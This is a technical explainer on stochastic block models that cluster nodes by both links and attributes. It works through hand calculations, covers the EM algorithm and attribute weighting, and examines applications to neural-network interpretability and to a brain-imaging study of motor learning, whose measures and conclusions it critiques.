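# Finding functional modules in neural networks by clustering weights and activations together

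## Neurons, graphs and the question being asked

Community detection methods divide the nodes of a network into groups, usually so that nodes link more densely within a group than between groups. Attributed community detection also uses measurements made on each node. Neuroscientists have applied it to brain networks, where the nodes are brain regions, the links represent how strongly the activity of two regions is correlated, and the measurement is how active each region is during a task. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and language models, provide both kinds of data. The connections between their units have known strengths, and anyone who runs the network can record how active each unit becomes. Clustering units by both connections and activity might therefore identify the network's functional modules.

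### A network small enough to check by hand

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. A biological neuron does much more than this, as He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) stress in a review of what neuroscience can offer the study of artificial networks.

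A small example network has two inputs, x and y, a layer of four neurons, and two outputs, P and Q. It uses a very common nonlinear function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Neurons 1 and 2 receive x with weights 1 and −1, respectively, and neurons 3 and 4 receive y with the same two weights. P adds the activations of neurons 1 and 2, Q adds those of neurons 3 and 4, and every other weight is zero.

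When x = 3 and y = −2, neuron 1 has activation 3, and neuron 2 has activation 0 because its sum is −3. Neuron 3 has activation 0 and neuron 4 has activation 2, so P = 3 and Q = 2. For other inputs too, P is the absolute value of x and Q is the absolute value of y.

In a real network, a training procedure sets the weights through a very large number of small adjustments. Because nobody chooses the weights directly, the engineers who built the network usually cannot tell what a given neuron is for. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

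### From network to graph

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some pairs of them, and an edge may have a strength. The small network becomes a graph if every input, neuron and output is a node and every nonzero weight is an edge, with the weight's absolute value as its strength. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used essentially this recipe on image classifiers. An attribute is a measurement attached to a node, such as a person's age in a social network. For a neuron the simplest attribute is its mean activation over some set of inputs. (Papers on the subject also write "metadata", "annotation" or "covariate".)

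A partition puts every node into exactly one group, and a community is one of the groups that a clustering algorithm returns. In the small network, the edges form two separate pieces, so an algorithm that uses the weights will put neurons 1 and 2 in one community and neurons 3 and 4 in another. If the inputs are nearly always positive, neurons 1 and 3 are mostly active and neurons 2 and 4 are mostly silent, so an algorithm that uses mean activation will instead group 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The partitions differ because the algorithms used different data, not because either made a mistake.

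### Communities and functional modules

Even a single kind of data can often be divided into communities in more than one good way. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call the task ill-defined because researchers share no universal definition of a community. The standard example is a network of friendships among the 34 members of a karate club that split into two factions after a dispute. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, scored many ways of dividing the club in two with a stochastic block model, a probability model in which the chance of an edge depends only on the communities of its two ends. Division by faction scored well, but a quite different division, which separated leaders from followers, scored higher.

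Peel and colleagues also proved that community detection has no unique solution in general, since different processes, each with its own true groups, can generate exactly the same network. They further proved that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible community detection problem. An algorithm can still do better than others on a restricted class of networks whose structure suits it. Only experiments can settle whether trained neural networks are such a class for joint clustering.

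So whether a group of neurons counts as a community depends on the algorithm and its data. Calling the group a functional module is a stronger claim, because it means that the group carries out an identifiable computation. Showing that a community is also a functional module requires intervening in the network.

Ablation is the usual way to test what a group of neurons does. The experimenter removes the group from the network, most simply by setting its activations to zero, and measures what the network can no longer do. Some experimenters instead replace each activation with the neuron's average, or with its activation on a different input.

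If removing a group of neurons makes a network fail one task, that is weak evidence of a module, because those neurons may have served every task. In a double dissociation, removing one group harms task A but not task B, and removing another group harms B but not A. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, describe this as neuroscience's gold standard for establishing modularity. They add that researchers often settle for selectivity, meaning that a neuron responds more to one kind of input than to another. Selectivity is only a correlation, and a network can be modular even where no single neuron is specialised.

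In the small network, the grouping {1, 2} and {3, 4} passes the test. Setting neurons 1 and 2 to zero leaves P stuck at zero but Q still working, and setting neurons 3 and 4 to zero breaks Q but not P. The rival grouping, {1, 3} and {2, 4}, also passes if the tasks are different. Without neurons 1 and 3, the network fails on positive numbers but handles negative ones correctly, and without neurons 2 and 4 it does the reverse. Whether a double dissociation holds therefore depends on which tasks are tested. An experimenter who tests only "size of x" and "size of y" would reject the rival grouping and miss a real division of labour.

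In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used a gradient-based estimate to pick the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks. They then replaced those neurons' activations with activations from an altered version of the problem. Interfering with the neurons behind one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on tasks of other kinds by less than 0.5%. The separation was less clean for tasks about the physical world, where the figures were 16.0% and 4.1%. With their language neurons disrupted, models made grammatical errors but largely kept their ability to reason. With their physical-reasoning neurons disrupted, they reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

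Han and colleagues started with a list of tasks and looked for the neurons behind each, so they did not use clustering to propose the groups. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found groups first and then investigated what they did. They linked neurons of the language model Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influenced the same predictions, ran community detection on the resulting graph, and tested each "candidate" community by ablation. One community that passed consists of six neurons, spread over six layers, that make the model more likely to choose words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The intact model continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but it switches to "crucial" when the six neurons are removed. Removing six random neurons barely changes most predictions after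 "an".

### Why researchers want groups

Interpretability is the study of how trained networks produce their outputs. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has about 459,000 MLP neurons, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Explaining them one at a time would be slow, and nobody could keep all the explanations in mind. Filan and colleagues point out that an analyst can instead inspect each module separately, then combine the findings to explain the whole system. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) similarly hoped that clusters of neurons could provide a level of description above the single neuron.

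Besides saving labour, studying neurons in groups helps because some make little sense alone. Neuron 2 in the small network is active when x is negative, so someone who studied it in isolation would call it a detector of negative numbers. Its role in computing the size of x is clear only when it is studied with neuron 1. The same problem arises in a larger network with the six neurons behind "an". Shilov and colleagues switched off nearly everything else in the six layers, then removed members of the group in every combination. Removing any one neuron made almost no difference, so a researcher who tested them only one by one would have concluded that none mattered, but removing several together could badly disrupt the prediction.

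### Where the idea comes from

The proposal to cluster on links and measurements together entered neuroscience as a way to combine two approaches in the field. Brain mapping describes a mental function by how active each brain region is while a person performs a task, while network neuroscience describes it by the pattern of connections among regions, often functional connectivity, the statistical dependence between the activity of two regions. Murphy, Gu and colleagues (2016) expressed this difference mathematically in *Explicitly Linking Regional Activation and Function Connectivity*. For a brain divided into 112 regions, as in their study of people learning a motor skill, brain mapping yields a list of 112 numbers and network neuroscience yields a table with an entry for each of the 6,216 pairs. They combined both kinds of data in a graph with attributes and built a model to find groups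 of regions that connect densely with one another and also have similar activation. They expected a gain because the two sources "need not be fully redundant".

Newman and Clauset (2015) had made the general case for such models a year earlier. *Structure and inference in annotated networks* combined edges with node attributes and recovered known communities in artificial test networks more accurately than any method could from the edges alone. Their method estimates from the data how strongly the attributes are related to the communities, and uses only the edges if they are unrelated.

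Later, *Stochastic Block Models with Multiple Continuous Attributes* (2018) allowed several measurements per node. Bazinet, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Assortative mixing in micro-architecturally annotated brain connectomes*, objected that the usual graph of the brain leaves out the biology of each region, and attached molecular and cellular measurements to the nodes. *Robust Community Detection for Noisy Networks with Covariates* (2026) adapts community detection with node attributes to networks with unreliable edges and applies it to functional brain networks.

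Murphy and colleagues computed both edges and attributes from the same noisy brain scans, whereas in an artificial network the weights and activations are known exactly. The activations depend entirely on the weights and the inputs, so they add information about the inputs that the weights lack. The small network's weights don't show that x and y are usually positive, and that fact alone produced the second grouping.

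### Three claims to test

The idea that joint clustering can find functional modules in trained networks combines three claims, and each could be false even if the ones before it are true.

1. Clustering on connectivity and activity together finds groups of neurons that neither source finds alone.
2. Those groups are functional modules.
3. The result does not depend on arbitrary choices of edges and attributes.

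Testing claim 1 requires clustering the same network three times, by connectivity, by activity, and by both together. Hod and colleagues clustered image classifiers by weights and, separately, by correlated activations, so their results cover each source alone but not the combination. The joint clustering must differ from the other two by more than repeated runs of the same algorithm can differ from each other. The model of Murphy and colleagues, for example, could return different communities from different starting values. They ran it 50 times on each network and kept the most probable result.

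Testing claim 2 requires ablation with suitable comparisons. Removing any large set of neurons does some harm, so each group should be compared with a random group of the same size from the same layer, the control that Hod and colleagues used. To justify the extra machinery, the joint groups should also beat those found from weights alone and from activity alone. The 2018 paper on multiple attributes notes that community detection is hard to validate because networks with known answers are scarce, and it uses the prediction of missing links and attributes instead. Artificial networks are easier to test because experimenters can switch off a chosen set of neurons as often as they like, which they can seldom do with regions of a human brain. However, He and colleagues warn that other components can make up for the missing ones, so an ablation that does no harm does not prove that the group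 did nothing.

Claim 3 is the easiest to overlook. An edge between two neurons may stand for the weight between them, the correlation of their activations, or how often both influence the same prediction. Each neuron's attribute may be its mean activation or something else. The analyst must also decide how much the attributes count relative to the edges and how finely to divide the network. When Murphy and colleagues gave the attributes a large weight, the communities followed the pattern of activation, but with a small weight they hardly reflected it. Shilov and colleagues found their communities sensitive to the text used to build the graph and to the setting that controls group size. Some of this sensitivity is harmless, since a finer setting may split a real module into real parts. The claim fails if groups that pass the ablation tests under one reasonable setting disappear under another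 equally reasonable one.

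## How the joint model groups nodes by their links and their attributes

Clustering nodes by both links and attributes requires a way to weigh the two kinds of evidence against each other. A stochastic block model (SBM) does this by assigning a probability to the observed links and attributes under any proposed division of the nodes into communities. The analyst then looks for the division that makes this probability highest.

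### Links alone

In the basic SBM, which Holland, Laskey and Leinhardt proposed in 1983, each node $i$ belongs to one of $K$ communities, written $z_i$, and a table $\theta$ lists the chance of an edge for each pair of communities. If $A_{ij}$ is 1 when nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 when they do not, the probability of the whole network is

$$\Pr(A \mid z, \theta) = \prod_{i<j} \theta_{z_i z_j}^{A_{ij}} \, (1 - \theta_{z_i z_j})^{1 - A_{ij}}$$

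Every pair of nodes contributes one factor, which is $\theta$ if the edge exists and $1-\theta$ if it does not. The product of these factors is called the likelihood when it is used to compare values of $z$ and $\theta$. For a given division, the best value for each entry of $\theta$ is the fraction of possible edges that exist, so the hard part is finding the division.

Under this formula, two nodes belong to the same community if they link to the rest of the network in the same way, so communities need not be densely linked inside. Depending on $\theta$, edges may run mostly within communities, mostly between them, or mostly to a central core. In the four-neuron network described earlier, neurons 1 and 2 share no edge, but both link to the input x and the output P, so an SBM can put them in the same community.

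### Links with strengths

The basic stochastic block model (SBM) uses only the presence or absence of each edge. An analyst with edge strengths could keep only the strong edges, but that can destroy the pattern. Aicher, Jacobs and Clauset (2014), in *Learning Latent Block Structure in Weighted Networks*, give an example with four groups numbered 1 to 4, in which each edge's strength is the smaller of its two nodes' group numbers plus a little noise. The basic SBM finds at most three of the four groups, whatever the cutoff.

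Their weighted SBM replaces the chance of an edge with a probability distribution over its strength. If the distribution is normal, each pair of communities has its own mean and variance. The general form covers any distribution in the exponential family, a large class that includes the normal, the Poisson and the yes-or-no distribution of the basic SBM:

$$\Pr(A \mid z, \theta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{ij} T(A_{ij}) \cdot \eta(\theta_{z_i z_j})\Big)$$

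Here $T$ lists the features of an edge that the distribution depends on, and $\eta$ gives the coefficient on each. For the normal distribution, these features are the edge's strength, its square and the constant 1. The algorithm therefore needs only the totals of these features for each pair of communities, which keeps the fitting manageable.

Aicher and colleagues tried both versions, without node attributes, on the 32 teams of the American National Football League. An edge connected two teams that had played each other in 2009, and its strength was the average difference in score. With four groups, the version based on the existence of edges recovered the league's official structure, because the schedule follows that structure. The version based on edge strengths instead grouped the teams by skill, mixing the official groups.

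Continuous strengths can also make the likelihood infinite. This happens when the few edges between two small communities all have the same strength, because the best-fitting variance is then zero. A search for the highest likelihood could therefore settle on a meaningless division. Aicher and colleagues prevent this with a prior distribution on the parameters, which in effect adds a few imaginary edges between every pair of communities.

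### Two ways to bring in attributes

*Community Detection with Node Attributes and Its Generalization* (Li, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of model. In the first, communities generate both the links and the attributes. In the second, attributes predict the communities, which then generate the links.

*Stochastic Block Models with Multiple Continuous Attributes* takes the former approach. Each community $c$ has a multivariate Gaussian distribution, with a mean $\mu_c$ for every attribute and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ that describes how the attributes vary together. For a given division, the probability of the data is

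$$p(A, X \mid z) = p(A \mid z, \theta) \prod_i \mathcal{N}(x_i \mid \mu_{z_i}, \Sigma_{z_i})$$

Multiplying the two parts assumes that edges and attributes are independent given the community. This means that among nodes of the same community, a node's attributes carry no further information about its links. When that assumption fails, the model counts some of the evidence twice and becomes too confident.

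The assumption is doubtful in both of the paper's biological applications. The first network linked people, 121 in all, if their gut bacteria were similar, and each person's attributes were five summaries of the same bacterial counts. The second linked 82 proteins, and each protein's attributes counted the types of protein within four links of it, so the attributes depended partly on the links.

In the model of Newman and Clauset, attributes predict communities. A node with attribute value $x$ belongs to community $s$ with probability $\gamma_{sx}$, before anyone looks at its links. This is a prior probability, but the algorithm learns it from the data. The likelihood adds up every possible assignment of nodes to communities:

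$$P(A \mid \Theta, \Gamma, x) = \sum_{s} P(A \mid \Theta, s) \prod_u \gamma_{s_u, x_u}$$

The likelihood is the probability of the links $A$ given the attributes, so explaining the attributes does not in itself improve a division's score. Newman and Clauset explain that if the attributes are unrelated to the communities, the learned prior becomes the same for every attribute value and has no effect on the result.

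They tested this on friendships among 795 school students. They divided the students into two communities three times, using a different attribute each time, and measured how closely the communities matched the attribute by normalised mutual information (NMI). NMI is 0 when an attribute carries no information about the communities and 1 when it determines them. Grade scored 0.881 and ethnicity 0.820. Gender scored 0.003 because no good division of the friendships followed it. The algorithm instead returned a division that mixed grade and ethnicity.

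The two designs differ most when the attributes form their own groups. Suppose half the nodes have values near 0 and half have values near 10, with no relation to the links. In the Gaussian model, dividing the nodes by attribute makes the attribute data far more probable, so the model may produce that division even without support from the links. The same division has no advantage in Newman and Clauset's model.

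One advantage of the Gaussian model is that it can predict a node's attributes from its links. In the gut bacteria network, its predictions had a mean relative error of 0.21, compared with 0.26 for averaging the attributes of the node's neighbours. In the protein network, the errors were 0.21 and 0.48, though the prediction should be fairly easy there because the attributes were counted along the links.

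Li also proposes a third design, in which attributes affect the probability of an edge both directly and through the communities. Attributes can then help recover communities they are not correlated with, because they account for some of the variation in the edges.

### One node by hand

Suppose communities A and B have four known members each, and a ninth node has edges to three members of A and one member of B. The chance of an edge is 0.6 within a community and 0.2 between communities. The ninth node is equally likely to belong to either community before we consider its links or its attribute.

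If the node belongs to A, the probability of its edges is 0.6³ × 0.4 for the four members of A, times 0.2 × 0.8³ for the four members of B, or about 0.00885. If it belongs to B, the probability is 0.2³ × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4³, or about 0.000246. The edges are therefore 36 times as likely if the node belongs to A.

The node's attribute is 2. Attributes in A have mean 0, those in B have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A value of 2 is at the centre of B's distribution and two standard deviations from A's, so it is $e^{-2}$, or about 0.135, times as probable under A as under B. Multiplying the edge-based odds of 36 to 1 by 0.135 gives odds of about 4.9 to 1 for A. The probability that the node belongs to A is therefore 83%, down from 97% based on the edges alone.

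Now suppose the analyst gives the attribute more weight by squaring its factor. The attribute then multiplies the odds by $e^{-4}$, which lowers them to about 0.66 to 1, so the node moves to B even though the data are the same. The node switches sides when the exponent passes about 1.8.

Newman and Clauset's design gives the same answer for this node if its learned prior is 12% for A and 88% for B, because those figures have the same ratio. Whether the attribute enters as a density or as a prior makes no difference for a single node with known parameters, but it does when the parameters have to be learned.

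### Learning the parameters

The analyst knows neither the communities nor the parameters, but could easily estimate either from the other. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the two.

The E-step estimates the communities. For every node it repeats the calculation above, using the current parameters. In the Gaussian model, the probability $q_{ic}$ that node $i$ belongs to community $c$ is

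$$q_{ic} = \frac{\pi_c \; p(x_i \mid c) \; p(a_i \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} \pi_{c'} \; p(x_i \mid c') \; p(a_i \mid c')}$$

where $\pi_c$ is the overall share of nodes in community $c$, $x_i$ is the node's attributes and $a_i$ is its pattern of edges.

The M-step then estimates the parameters, counting each node as a partial member of every community:

$$\mu_c = \frac{\sum_i q_{ic}\, x_i}{\sum_i q_{ic}}, \qquad \theta_{cd} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} q_{ic}\, q_{jd}\, A_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} q_{ic}\, q_{jd}}$$

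The new mean is a weighted average of the attributes, and a similar weighted average gives the covariance matrix. The new edge probability is the expected number of edges divided by the expected number of pairs. The two steps repeat until the likelihood almost stops rising.

The ninth node shows how the E-step and M-step can reinforce an early assignment. After the first E-step, it counts as 0.83 of a member of A. If the four established members have an average attribute of 0, the M-step moves A's mean from 0 to about 0.34. The node's attribute is now closer to A's mean, so with everything else held fixed, the next E-step raises its odds of belonging to A from 4.9:1 to about 9.1:1.

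Newman and Clauset use the same two steps, but their M-step sets the prior $\gamma_{sx}$ to the average probability of belonging to community $s$ among nodes with attribute $x$. If boys and girls are spread over the communities in the same proportions, that average is the same for both, so gender doesn't affect the community assignments.

Their E-step is harder to compute exactly because it sums over every possible assignment of nodes to communities, and the number of assignments grows exponentially with the number of nodes. With two communities and 112 nodes, there are about 5 × 10³³ assignments. They approximate the sum with belief propagation, which repeatedly updates each node's membership probabilities using those of its neighbours, and have applied the method to a network of over 1.4 million nodes.

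### Does combining the two sources help?

*Stochastic Block Models with Multiple Continuous Attributes* tests the joint model on an artificial network of 200 nodes in four communities. The chance of an edge was 0.25 within a community and 0.10 between communities, and each node had eight attributes drawn from its community's Gaussian distribution. An ordinary SBM using only the edges reached an NMI of 0.65 with the true communities, k-means clustering using only the attributes reached 0.68, and the joint model using both reached 0.83.

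Such a gain is what one would expect when two noisy sources describe the same groups. The test was also favourable to the joint model, since the data came from exactly the kind of process that it assumes. It shows that the algorithm can combine two sources when they agree, and leaves open what happens when links and attributes reflect different groups. (How weak the links can become before no algorithm can find the communities is a separate question, with its own mathematics.)

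### The model used on brain networks

Murphy and colleagues combined the weighted SBM with Newman and Clauset's treatment of a continuous attribute. Because a continuous attribute has no fixed list of values, the prior has to be a smooth curve giving the probability of each community at every value. Both papers build the curve from Bernstein polynomials, after rescaling the attribute to lie between 0 and 1:

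$$P(z \mid x) = \sum_{j=0}^{P} \gamma_{zj} B_j(x), \qquad B_j(x) = \binom{P}{j} x^j (1-x)^{P-j}$$

With degree $P = 1$, the polynomials are $1-x$ and $x$, and the curve is a straight line. If the coefficients for community A are 0.9 and 0.2, the probability of A falls from 0.9 at $x = 0$ to 0.2 at $x = 1$. Higher degrees allow more bends, so a low degree keeps the curve from fitting every individual node. The polynomials add up to 1, so if the coefficients for each $j$ also add up to 1 across communities, the curves give proper probabilities.

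The full model of Murphy and colleagues multiplies the edge part by an attribute part with an exponent:

$$\Pr(A, x \mid z, \theta) = \prod_{i<j} h(A_{ij}) \exp\big(T(A_{ij}) \cdot \eta(\theta_{z_i z_j})\big) \Big[\prod_i \sum_{j=0}^{P} \gamma_{z_i j} B_j(x_i)\Big]^{\alpha n}$$

The factor $h$ does not depend on the communities. A network of $n$ nodes has roughly $n^2/2$ edge terms but only $n$ attribute terms, so the model raises the attribute part to the power $n$ to bring the two to a similar size. The analyst can then adjust the balance with the weighting parameter $\alpha$.

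Edges dominate an ordinary probability model because they outnumber the attribute measurements and each edge is a piece of evidence, so their dominance is not an error in itself. In the study of 112 brain regions by Murphy and colleagues, setting $\alpha = 1$ treats a region's single measurement as 112 independent measurements that all agreed. The ordinary product corresponds to $\alpha = 1/112$, or about 0.009. The researchers varied $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 20, so their lowest setting was close to an ordinary joint model, and their highest raised each attribute term to the power 2,240. In the nine-node example, $\alpha = 1$ would mean an exponent of 9 and odds of about 1.8 million to 1 for B.

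An analyst may still have good reason to reweight the evidence. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Sales-Pardo and Guimerà (2021) use a similar weight in *Node metadata can produce predictability transitions in network inference problems*, and point out that it makes sense if attributes are more or less reliable than links. That depends on the quality of the measurements, which cannot be judged from the number of nodes.

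### What the attribute term measures

Murphy and colleagues write the attribute term as $\Pr(x \mid z)$, the probability of an attribute given a community. But they follow Newman and Clauset in requiring the coefficients to sum to 1 across communities, which makes the term $\Pr(z \mid x)$, the probability of a community given an attribute. $\Pr(x \mid z)$ would have to sum to 1 over all attribute values.

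This distinction means that the term can become constant, so their model keeps Newman and Clauset's mechanism for dropping useless attributes. It also means that the likelihood cannot be used to choose $\alpha$, although Murphy and colleagues suggest this as one option. Raising a probability to a higher power can only shrink it or leave it unchanged, so increasing $\alpha$ can never raise the likelihood of a given fit. A search for the highest likelihood would therefore tend to return the smallest $\alpha$ tried, whatever the data.

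### When do mismatched attributes drop out?

According to Murphy and colleagues, the model ignores attributes that do not match the structure of the network, and the communities then depend only on the links. But at $\alpha = 20$ their communities followed the attributes, even though a region's attribute was not significantly correlated with its overall connectivity.

Suppose the links support two equal communities that are unrelated to the attributes. If the attributes drop out, each node's attribute term is 1/2. If the communities copy the attributes instead, the term can approach 1. Copying can therefore double each node's term, and the exponent raises this factor of 2 to $2^{\alpha n}$. Over a network of 112 nodes at $\alpha = 1$, the total gain is as large as if every edge value had become four times more probable. The attributes will drop out only if copying them reduces the probability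 of the edge values by more than this gain. For other values of $\alpha$, the equivalent factor per edge value is roughly $4^\alpha$, which is 1.01 at $\alpha = 0.01$ and more than a trillion at $\alpha = 20$.

Edges may not contribute even a factor of 4. Murphy and colleagues measured connectivity on a scale from 0 to 1 and modelled it with a Poisson distribution, which is meant for counts. If the values went into the model unscaled, the best possible division can beat the worst by a factor of at most about 1.4 per edge, on average. At $\alpha = 1$, attributes that form two clear groups would then determine the grouping, however badly they matched the links. The claim is reasonable at the bottom of the range Murphy and colleagues explored but wrong at the top.

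Murphy and colleagues also ran the model with attribute values shuffled among the regions, and found communities very different from those they got with the real values. Comparing the communities from the shuffled data with those found from the edges alone would help show whether the shuffled values had any influence. If they had none, the two sets of communities should match apart from variation between runs.

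Whether the attributes come to determine the groups gradually or suddenly as their weight increases seems to depend on the case. *Modularity-like objective function in annotated networks* (2017) describes an artificial network of 2,000 nodes, 20% of them wrongly labelled, in which the communities gradually shifted to match the labels as the weight on the labels rose. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues found a sudden switch in artificial data on 200 users rating 200 items. The attributes had no significant effect on predictions of unseen ratings until their weight passed a threshold, after which they dominated. If the attributes were unrelated to the true groups, the predictions abruptly became worse at that threshold. One would expect a sudden switch when two very different divisions of the nodes are possible and the weight determines which scores higher.

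### Starting points

EM raises the likelihood until no small change can improve it, so it may stop at a local optimum well short of the best division. Newman and Clauset note that assigning every node to the group indicated by its attribute is always a stable solution of their equations. If the algorithm starts from that assignment, it stays there even when the links do not support it. The method therefore discards useless attributes only if the analyst tries other starting points and keeps the solution with the highest likelihood.

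Newman and Clauset used at least ten random starts for each network. They discarded runs that converged slowly because these tended to reach wrong solutions, and allowing up to 1,000 steps often gave worse results than stopping at 20 or 100. *Stochastic Block Models with Multiple Continuous Attributes* starts from communities found by the Louvain algorithm, a fast method that uses only the links. This is efficient and stable, but it may miss a better solution that matches the attributes more closely.

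### Nodes with many links

In most real networks, some nodes have far more links than others. The basic SBM tends to put all the well-connected nodes into one community, since a high number of links is itself a pattern that the model can fit. Degree correction removes this effect. (A node's degree is its number of links.) In Newman and Clauset's version, the probability of an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$ is

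$$p_{uv} = d_u d_v \theta_{s_u, s_v}$$

where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees of the two nodes. A node with 20 links should then have twice as many links to every community as a similar node with 10, so the number of links no longer distinguishes them. What matters is how each node divides its links among the communities.

Aicher and colleagues correct for the number of edges each node has, but leave correcting for their total strength to future work. Their degree correction would do little in a network where almost every possible edge exists and only the strengths differ. The Gaussian model for several attributes has no degree correction and does not use edge strengths.

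Attributes can cause the same problem. Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Corrected Stochastic Block Model (DC2SBM)*, consider attributes that are counts, such as the number of times an author uses each keyword. Without a correction, a model may group authors with many keywords together regardless of what they write about. Some earlier models used a node's degree to correct both its links and its attributes, which works only if well-connected nodes also have high attribute counts. Chang and colleagues instead give each node one correction factor for links and another for attributes, and learn both from the data. Clustering neurons could similarly group together those with large activations on all inputs.

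*Robust Community Detection for Noisy Networks with Covariates* combines degree correction with Gaussian attributes, but treats the attributes as independent within a community. The model therefore has far fewer numbers to estimate than one with a full covariance matrix, which has 36 separate entries per community for eight attributes. It also requires edges to be at least as common within communities as between them, after allowing for degree, so, unlike an ordinary SBM, it cannot find groups whose members link mainly to other groups.

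### How many communities

All these models need a value for $K$, the number of communities. Likelihood alone can't be used to choose it, because splitting a community never makes the best fit worse, and putting every node in its own community would fit the edges perfectly. Newman and Clauset leave the choice to the user.

Aicher and colleagues compare numbers of communities, $K$, by the probability of the data averaged over all plausible parameter values. Extra communities add parameters, most settings of which fit badly, so the average falls unless those communities improve the fit enough to compensate. On artificial networks with eight groups of ten nodes, this score peaked at or near $K = 8$ when the groups were reasonably distinct. *Robust Community Detection for Noisy Networks with Covariates* uses the widely applicable information criterion, which measures the fit to both edges and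 attributes and subtracts a penalty for how much that fit varies across plausible parameter values.

Murphy and colleagues chose the number of communities, $K$, that gave the highest model likelihood, excluding $K = 1$. The method correctly found four communities in artificial networks and gave two for the brain data. A heavy weight on the attributes can also prevent the method from finding communities that the links support. For example, with 112 nodes at $\alpha = 1$, going from two to three equal communities that the attributes cannot predict lowers the score as much as making every edge value about 2.3 times less probable.

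Adding attributes may raise or lower the number of communities. In *Stochastic Block Models with Multiple Continuous Attributes*, adding them reduced the number from seven to six in the gut bacteria network and raised it from five to nine in the protein network.

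## What the joint model found in brain data

Murphy and colleagues applied their joint model to brain scans of 20 people who were learning to type short sequences with one hand. They concluded that activation and connectivity are largely separate aspects of brain function, and that people learned faster when the two were less alike. Both conclusions depend on measures that can be interpreted in other ways, and larger studies published since partly suggest the opposite.

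### The experiment

The volunteers practised at home for six weeks and were scanned at the start and after two, four and six weeks. On each trial they pressed ten keys in the order shown on a screen, as quickly and accurately as they could. They learned six sequences, practising two rarely, two moderately and two heavily. By the last scan they had completed 230 trials of each rarely practised sequence and 2,120 of each heavily practised one, so the amount of practice depended on the sequence as well as the number of weeks. Murphy and colleagues timed each sequence from the first key press to the last, fitted a falling curve to each person's times, and used the steepness of the curve as that person's learning rate.

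The researchers computed the edges between the 112 brain regions using wavelet coherence, which measures how consistently two signals rise and fall together within a band of frequencies. The band here was one cycle every 8 to 17 seconds. Each network covered one to two minutes of the task.

For each region's attribute, Murphy and colleagues estimated how steadily activation declined with practice, because earlier work had suggested that such changes reveal more about learning than the level of activation does. The values were highest in visual regions, most negative in motor regions and close to zero elsewhere. The attribute summarises all six weeks, so each person has one fixed list of 112 values, while the edges differ from scan to scan. Any change over time in how well the two match must therefore come from the edges.

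The researchers used two communities, the number with the highest likelihood, for every person and scan. Fixing the number ensures that differences between people don't come from differences in the number of communities, but two is very coarse for a brain. Widely used maps of the brain's functional networks have 7 or 12. With only two communities, the model cannot separate the motor system, the visual system and the rest of the brain from one another.

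### How closely the communities followed the attribute

Murphy and colleagues compared communities with attributes using mutual information, which is NMI without the normalisation. The average was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The maximum for two communities is 1 in bits or 0.69 with natural logarithms, so the average match was weak in either unit, and it varied widely between networks.

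To check that the match was more than chance, the researchers measured how well the communities from their runs with shuffled attribute values matched the original, unshuffled attribute. The communities from the real data matched it much better (t = 27.91, p = 1.46 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸). But the real values influenced only one of the two sets of communities, so this would happen whenever the attribute has any influence on the model. The test therefore confirms that the attribute term works. Testing whether connectivity and activation share structure in the brain would require comparing each shuffled attribute with the communities produced from it.

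The tiny p-value is also misleading. A t of 27.91 gives a p-value that small only if the test treated well over a thousand networks as independent observations, but all of them came from the same 20 people.

Shuffling has a further weakness when the nodes have positions in space. Neighbouring brain regions tend to be connected and to have similar properties, so almost any smooth map of the brain will seem to match the network. Shuffling destroys this smoothness, which makes the test too easy to pass. Bazinet and colleagues instead compared real attributes with 10,000 artificial maps that were just as smooth. In all their networks, connected regions had similar attributes, but the same was true in the artificial maps. After this correction, none of five attributes was significantly related to the physical connections of the human brain, and three were related to its functional connectivity.

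Murphy and colleagues found no significant correlation between a region's attribute and the total strength of its edges, and took this as evidence that activity and connectivity are not redundant. However, total strength leaves out which regions those edges lead to. For example, a network could have two equally dense groups of regions, one with an attribute of 0 and the other with an attribute of 1. If every region had the same total strength, strength could not predict the attribute, even though the attribute would match the groups perfectly.

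### What the contribution measure captures

The results on learning use a quantity that Murphy and colleagues call the annotation contribution:

$$\mathcal{Y} = MI(x, z) - MI(x, z_0)$$

Here $MI$ is mutual information, $x$ is the attribute, $z$ is the division into communities from the joint model, and $z_0$ is the division from the weighted SBM without attributes. The contribution is how much better the communities match the attribute when the model uses it.

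Murphy and colleagues treat a high contribution as a sign that activity and connectivity are similar, because they expect the model to ignore attributes that do not match the network. The subtraction makes this reading unsafe. Suppose half the regions have a low attribute and half a high one, so that communities matching the attribute exactly have a mutual information of 1 bit. The contribution could then take these values:

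| Relation between links and attribute | Joint model | Links only | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links clearly follow the attribute | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Links follow the attribute, but too faintly to reveal it fully by themselves | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Links follow an unrelated division, and the attribute drops out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Links follow an unrelated division, and a heavy weight makes the communities copy the attribute | 1 | 0 | 1 |

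A contribution of zero can mean that the links and the attribute agree perfectly or not at all, and the contribution is highest when the model overrides the links. The average mutual information of 0.11 rules out wholesale copying of the attribute in most of the brain networks, but a low contribution is still ambiguous. The mutual information for the links alone would help distinguish the two cases, because it is high when the links already follow the attribute and near zero when they are unrelated to it.

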